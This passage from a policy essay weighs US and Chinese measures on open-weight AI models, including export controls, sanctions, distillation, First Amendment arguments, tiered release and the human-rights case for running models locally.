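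That reasoning applies poorly to weights, because hardly anyone reads them to learn what a developer thinks, and a training program chose the numbers. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech but found that the ban was aimed at what the program did. The government could defend controls on weights in the same way if the controls were aimed at a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

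The case for protecting weights as speech is stronger if it starts from the model's replies. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that what an AI model writes is speech and that the government shouldn't decide which answers it may give. If so, banning the weights takes away a means of producing speech, as a ban on printing presses would. This argument would be strong against a ban on models that praise the Communist Party, but much weaker against a narrow rule on models that can build a working cyberattack, because the government has a reason for that rule unrelated to anyone's opinions.

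Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide. One model is the Supreme Court's 1965 ruling on film censorship, which held that a censor must act quickly, go to court to block a film, and prove there that the law doesn't protect it. Commerce's order to Anthropic had none of these safeguards, since it came in a secret letter without warning.

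Sanctions law has its own protection for speech. The president can block dealings with foreigners by declaring an emergency, but Congress has barred the president from using this power to control "informational materials" such as books and films. The plaintiff in the June lawsuit argued that Anthropic's hosted models count as informational materials. Downloadable weights seem a better fit, because people can copy and keep them, as they can a film.

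### American measures against Chinese models

In July 2026, just before Moonshot published Kimi K3, American officials shifted from limiting the export of American models to keeping Chinese models out of the United States. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation and of gaining access to export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table".

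The Entity List names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply with certain goods, software or technology without a licence. It restricts what these organisations can receive, but Americans can still download what they publish. A listing therefore has little effect on open releases. For example, the Commerce Department listed Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, and the company has since published several leading models, including GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate a break-in to its own systems.

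Treasury sanctions would go further. They could stop an American company from paying Moonshot for API access, or from paying Alibaba the share of revenue it asks of companies that host its largest models. It's less certain that they could stop anyone from downloading free weights, because the law protects informational materials.

A ban based on a model's origin would need a different legal power. A 2019 executive order lets Commerce block technology from countries it calls foreign adversaries, and the department used it in 2024 to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. According to the Harvard essay, the order was designed for imports, so it was a poor basis for the action against Anthropic but would be a natural one for a ban on Chinese models. Congress could also legislate. In early 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban importing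 AI models, including open ones, from China or exporting them there.

Either kind of ban would have to define what counts as a Chinese model, and some models are hard to classify. Perplexity's R1 1776 is a Chinese model retrained by an American company, while DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version of R1 is an American model retrained by a Chinese company. A broad ban would also affect the many American open models that are versions of Chinese ones.

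A milder measure would be to require companies to label products that run on Chinese weights, so that a customer such as a bank or hospital could decide for itself whether to use them. But the government would have to rely largely on companies' honesty, since developers can remove the fingerprints that reveal which earlier model theirs is based on. It would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model.

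In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) predicted in July that some Chinese companies were certain to join the Entity List. Much of the American industry soon objected to wider limits. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) describes an open letter that Nvidia organised to defend open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign.

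By November, two House committee chairmen were still asking the government to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure, which they would have had little reason to do if a general ban were already in force. A rule limited to government work is the easiest to defend in court, because the government is choosing its own tools. Several states adopted similar rules in early 2025, barring DeepSeek from official devices.

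These measures could protect American users from hidden flaws or political bias in Chinese models, and they could cost Chinese developers some American revenue. They would do almost nothing to limit other states' use of the same models, since Yandex, for example, could still download Kimi if Congress banned it.

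## Should open releases be restricted to keep them from rival states?

In 2024, a restriction on American companies would at least have covered the strongest open-weight models. The strongest are now Chinese, so it would no longer cover them. People still argue for four policies: restricting releases, publishing more American models, publishing only models that pass safety tests, and protecting open weights because people living under repressive governments need them.

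### McCaul's case for restriction

Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican behind the ENFORCE Act, compared AI's potential to the Manhattan Project in remarks that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in May 2024. He wanted to curb the transfer of "military-grade AI systems" to adversaries such as China, WTTL reports. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, argued that the most advanced models would soon cost billions of dollars to produce but almost nothing to move across a border, so a rival could get for free what an American company had paid for.

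McCaul was inconsistent about whether his bill was meant to cover open-weight models. He told the committee that it would let the Commerce Department control closed systems without "affecting open-source models", according to MeriTalk. A day earlier, the ACLU (2024) and other civil-liberties groups had warned the committee that the bill would let the department effectively ban publishing AI systems online. In November, after Reuters reported on the Chinese military chatbot ChatBIT, McCaul called the bill necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands". Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* quotes this statement and disagrees with it. ChatBIT's developers had used Llama, an open model, so a bill that left open models alone couldn't have stopped them.

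McCaul's case depends on American models being better than anything China could get elsewhere. That was true when Meta released the first Llama in early 2023. It is no longer true of open models, because by late 2024, as Just Security pointed out, China had numerous models of its own that matched or beat the ones American companies had released.

The best closed American models are still about three months ahead of the best Chinese one, so a ban on publishing their weights would help protect that lead. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already keep those weights private for their own reasons. The ban would matter only if one of them, or a new competitor, decided to publish the weights of its best model.

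### Restricting Chinese developers instead

Many people who favour restrictions today want to aim them at Chinese developers. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It recommends going "on offense" against the companies, which it accuses of smuggling American chips, renting others abroad and distilling American models. It also cites tests by the American government's AI testing institute, in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. That difference matters for petty criminals, but not much for a hostile government, which can remove a model's refusals itself.

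Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar position in a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website. Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or much deeper repression. On this view, it hardly matters whether the weights are public, since the most dangerous model might be one a lab trains in secret for the army. Amodei therefore opposes banning Chinese open models and wants the United States to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and large-scale distillation. Anthropic would gain if its Chinese competitors slowed down, though it would gain more directly from the ban Amodei opposes.

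These proposals work only if a shortage of chips holds Chinese labs back. An article on the national-security site Lawfare argues that the shortage hasn't held them back, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip controls. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics cites a study of a 2007 American rule on exports to China. Imports of the controlled goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies.

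A narrowing gap doesn't prove that the controls failed. It might have closed faster without them, and DeepSeek's founder has told investors how short of chips China is. But the controls may delay China only briefly. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* estimated in mid-2026 that a lack of chips and tighter limits on distillation would delay a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos by months, or a year at most. Kimi K3.1 Pro's later results in British hacking tests fit that estimate.

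Sanctions on the companies also do not remove Chinese labs' reasons for building and publishing models. A second Lawfare article makes this objection to proposals by Joe Khawam and Ryan Fedasiuk, who favour tools such as the Entity List, which restrict only what the labs receive. While Washington debated penalties, Chinese cities competed to offer rewards, such as Beijing's vouchers for computing time. Tighter chip controls could lead to more open releases, since a shortage of chips is one of the labs' reasons to publish.

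### Publishing more American models

The same 2024 Just Security article argued that other countries would build on open models regardless, so policymakers were really choosing between American and Chinese ones. It predicted that restricting American releases would give China much of the world market. Llama was still the most popular model family at the time, and the forecast has held up well. Qwen overtook Llama less than a year later, without any American ban.

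The argument became common in Washington after Kimi K3. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would cede leadership in them to other countries, and R Street Institute's *Model Panic* blames fear of open models for the United States losing ground to China. The open letter that Nvidia organised in July, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to open-source software. That software began as a challenge to companies that kept their code secret and now supports most of the internet and many American military systems. CNAS pointed out that the letter doesn't mention China.

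Supporters of this position assume that a country gains influence over those who use its models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how this could work for China. Chinese firms give away the weights, sell the products around them, and profit from the resulting dependence, as Huawei did with telephone networks. Such dependence is plausible for chips and cloud services, which customers have to keep paying for.

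The argument about influence is less convincing for the weights alone. Several governments, including Saudi Arabia's, have backed models built on Llama, but it's hard to name a decision that any of them made differently as a result. A base model's influence on what a chatbot writes is easier to see. The Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen reflected Beijing's views, and one built on an American model would presumably have reflected American assumptions.

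American developers would also need to publish models that people want, and Amazon's Ergo still trails Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American lab could publish a model as good as Kimi and give Chinese labs almost nothing they don't already have. A clearly better model would attract more users but also give away part of the American lead. McCaul's worry still applies to any model that is better than Kimi but not as good as the best closed ones.

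According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Chinese models win largely on price, because any company with servers can host them and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The think tank also says American open releases come irregularly, so developers can't plan around the next one. That would matter to a ministry choosing a model to build on for the next five years.

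American companies have started to release more open models. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which supports dissidents, reports that Meta and Nvidia released small ones on consecutive days in 2026. Nvidia then made a $6 billion deal with Poolside, an American start-up, to build much more capable open models.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to make safer open models a national priority. A safer American model would help a hospital or school that might otherwise install a Chinese one with weak safeguards, but it wouldn't stop a hacker or an intelligence service from choosing the Chinese model.

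### What allies can rely on

America's allies have reasons to distrust both the United States and China as AI suppliers. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly they could lose a hosted American model. Later that month, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quoted Saif Khan, a former American official, as expecting much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". Another speaker warned of a "Huawei model on steroids" if poorer countries came to rely on Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems.

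In October, Beijing published its draft export controls. Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, called them a potential shift in China's longtime embrace of open-weight models. Two weeks earlier, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, had predicted that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The draft fits this prediction only loosely, because it still grants automatic licences for publication.

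An ally such as Japan or Poland faces different risks from relying on hosted American models and on downloaded Chinese ones. An American order can cut off a hosted model immediately, while a Chinese ban on releases would only stop the ally from getting the next version of a model it had already downloaded. An ally that wants protection against both would do best to keep a downloaded copy of a good model and have more than one country that could supply the next. If the United States restricted its own open releases, it would remove one of the few alternatives to Chinese models.

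The American government can also sell AI to allies through the American AI Exports Program, which supports bundles of American chips, models and software. But CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the program's success may depend on whether it can satisfy countries that want control of their own AI. A country doesn't have that control if it relies on a hosted model that Washington can turn off, but with open weights it at least controls the version it already has.

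Jamison (2026) argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that if China restricts its best models, the United States has an opportunity to spread its own so widely that the rest of the world comes to depend on them. That might help American companies, but it would probably not reassure allies who worry about dependence.

### Do open weights discourage investment?

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, made a different objection to open weights after Kimi K3's announcement. In a post on X that onusoz (2026) reproduces in full, Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex" (capital spending) and so slow AI progress. If open models came to dominate, Ball thought one probable outcome was "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public good. While in government, Ball had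 heard from people who wanted the federal government to fund a data centre costing at least $10 billion, so that start-ups could train models cheaply and give them away.

The first claim can be put as a simple condition. Suppose a company can charge a high price for its model only until a free one matches it. Developing the model pays if

m × T > C

where C is the development cost, T is the number of months before a free equivalent appears, and m is the monthly profit from customers before subtracting that cost. If a model costs $3 billion and stays ahead for six months, it has to earn $500 million a month. If a free model matches it after three months, it has to earn $1 billion a month. A shorter lead therefore makes some projects unprofitable, and Ball is right about that much.

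Stout's reply, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, disputes the assumption that profits disappear once a free model catches up. Linux is a free operating system that does many of the same things as Windows, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud-computing business on it. They made their money from other products that became more valuable because the software was free. Nvidia's deal with Poolside fits this pattern, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Stout also points out that private companies supply open-source software, which is a public good, so Ball's prediction of state provision doesn't follow.

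Stout also argues that free models pose little threat to investment if customers keep paying for the best ones, and that if customers switch, the best models aren't worth the premium. The second claim doesn't always hold, because customers may switch after a Chinese lab has distilled the expensive model into a free one. In that case the expensive model was valuable, but its developer couldn't collect the reward. Economists usually expect too little investment when others can copy a product cheaply. Stout would treat this as a problem of fraudulent access, which Anthropic can fight by monitoring its own API, and thinks labs should secure their systems before asking anyone to restrict open models.

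Spending so far supports Stout's view. The largest American technology companies kept spending heavily on AI after DeepSeek published R1. They might have spent more without it, but free Chinese models didn't end the boom. Scientific American reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because its computers couldn't meet demand. This is weaker evidence that people will pay for a model they could get free, since the weights weren't yet public.

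Interconnects' *Kimi K3* notes that many people who shape the discussion have reasons to play down open models, and that Ball works for OpenAI, despite personally supporting open models. Many companies on the other side, Nvidia above all, earn more when open models spread.

Even if Ball is right about investment, restricting American releases wouldn't help much, because the strongest free competitors are Chinese. Ball's post doesn't propose a ban, but suggests that federal agencies could issue vague warnings about Chinese models, such as a bulletin about possible hidden "backdoors", until banks and other regulated companies stopped using them. The warnings "needn't be that well justified". Stout calls this protectionism without the usual burden of proof. In an ordinary trade case, the government would have to show that Chinese firms sold below cost and harmed American ones. It would also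 usually have to explain plausibly how the Chinese firms could later raise prices to recover their losses, which is hard to do after giving a product away.

### Publishing on conditions

The early 2025 Just Security article that opposed export controls on open models proposed instead choosing how to release each model based on its risks. Özcan and colleagues also favour tiered release. A regulator might let companies publish most models freely, delay the release of stronger ones while selected defenders use them, and require the most dangerous ones to stay on the developer's servers.

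Tests for such a system would have to include fine-tuning, as OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss did. A developer could also release a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. But if the weights came out six months after the hosted version, the model would face new closed models that could handle tasks about twice as long, at the rate Mozilla measured (2^(6 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 2.1).

Amodei wants mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it has alignment failures, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Whether open models are riskier would then be judged from the results rather than assumed.

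Leading American labs have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in exchange, any lab using this protection should have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they have passed independent risk evaluations. The safe harbour would cover only cooperation between labs, so it wouldn't protect them from lawsuits over harm that a published model caused.

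It's unclear how many labs would accept the deal. They want help against distillation, but anyone who holds a published model can distil it without limit or detection. They would probably publish older or smaller models, which would suit schools and offices but might not compete with Kimi. A fixed timetable is also hard to combine with a test that a model might fail.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that precautionary restrictions would leave people and businesses dependent on a handful of companies selling access, and that even leading models should be open by default. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), by contrast, raises the concern that Beijing's planned tiered controls could let dangerous models through. Nobody can reliably measure dangerous capabilities, so officials will sometimes set a limit in the wrong place, and a model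 that passes by mistake will spread worldwide. An American regulator would face the same difficulty.

Conditional release depends on one country's regulator being able to keep a dangerous ability out of public hands, which has become much harder. If American law barred publishing any model that could build a working cyberattack by itself, it would keep such American models off the market without making anyone safer, because Z.AI's GLM-5.3 can already do this. If the law allowed releases that added little to what was already public, each stronger Chinese release would loosen the restriction, as with the diffusion rule's threshold. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global and include the Chinese government, and thinks China might agree at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too. Some Chinese legal scholars do want to ban releases that could help with such weapons, but Beijing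 hasn't adopted the idea.

Like filtering, the tests would miss most of what authoritarian governments do with open models, such as sorting intercepted messages. Such conditions are a reasonable defense against terrorists and criminals but a poor one against a repressive state.

### The human-rights case

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, defends open weights on behalf of people whom authoritarian states watch. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, he describes a dissident planning a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her requests, a government can demand them, and a spy or disloyal employee can steal them. She also may not have a credit card that the company accepts. Running a model on her own laptop avoids these risks and the need for a card.

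HRF has given AI tools to dozens of activists, including the Venezuelan opposition leader Leopoldo López. Gladstein has seen activists use such tools to build apps for the families of political prisoners and ways to communicate when the internet is down. These examples come from a supporter and include no figures on how much the tools helped, but the need for privacy is easy to believe.

Gladstein's claim that open weights are "the only way" for a dissident to use AI without leaking information to a regime is too strong for the best models. Kimi K3 won't run on a laptop, and Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone aren't yet powerful enough to run the assistants activists need. HRF therefore also points activists to services such as Tinfoil, which runs Kimi K3 on its own machines and says it encrypts requests so that even its staff can't read them. HRF warns that this depends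 on the company's technology and isn't the same as running a model at home. A government can also block websites or shut down the internet, as Iran has done, which can stop people from downloading a model.

The police can download the same weights, and they have far more data and hardware. HRF describes an unsecured Chinese police database, apparently built for the city of Zhangjiakou, with nearly 12,000 entries on foreigners, including journalists. It combined passport details, addresses, financial records and camera footage. HRF itself warns that AI could make such a database much easier to search.

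Withholding model weights would hurt a Chinese dissident more than China's security ministry, which could get a private copy. The secret police of a poor dictatorship have fewer alternatives and gain more from open weights, so the rights-based case for open release is weaker there.

The case doesn't depend on which country makes the model, because Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, can't see what someone does with a downloaded copy. But the model's answers may still reflect Beijing's censorship, so HRF wants strong open models from democracies. It gives the example of Ornith, an American family of models that includes one small enough for a phone. Ornith's developers built it on Qwen, which is Chinese.

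HRF also criticises Mistral, the French company that publishes open weights, for agreeing to develop models and infrastructure with HUMAIN, a Saudi company linked to the state. HRF can consistently oppose this private assistance to a repressive government while celebrating published models that people can use "under any government". The Saudi government can already download Mistral's models, as anyone can, but the partnership gives it help that a Saudi activist doesn't get. Mistral's engineers will help build models tailored to Saudi Arabia and expand the infrastructure to run them.

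### Disagreements of fact and of value

Some of these disputes are empirical. The industry letter asserts that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly and a vaccine campaign takes years. Both could be right about different fields. The letter's claim may hold for software, where a company can fix a flaw within days of a model finding it.

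People also disagree about how much of Chinese labs' progress comes from distilling American models. Ball thought distillation couldn't explain away Kimi K3's performance, while the White House accused Moonshot of distilling on an industrial scale. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model "somewhat distilled" and about six months behind the closed leaders. Stopping distillation would also slow Chinese open releases if it accounts for most of China's progress, but the crackdown Amodei wants would achieve much less if it accounts for little.

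Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that when the effects of open models are uncertain, people focus on the benefits or risks in whatever area they already care about. An official who mainly wants the United States to stay ahead may see no gain in a model that helps America and China equally, while a developer in Uganda would see a large gain.

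Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes another such choice. Only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property, which could decide whether people live as independent farmers or as "corporate serfs", but they also remove the gatekeeper who might stop a criminal. A safety test can't measure how much crime a person would accept for that independence. Ball's "AI communism" also combines a prediction, that open models lead to state-run AI, with a value judgement. He calls that outcome a "dystopian hellscape", while some people who expect it would welcome cheap public AI.

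There is also a moral argument for restriction that doesn't depend on American models being the best. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, responded to the ChatBIT reports by complaining that the Chinese Communist Party was "co-opting" American AI (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2024). A person can object to an American company equipping a rival's army even if that army would soon have found an equally good Chinese model. Estimates of marginal risk don't resolve that objection, but supporters of restriction still have to decide whether avoiding complicity justifies withholding the model from everyone else.
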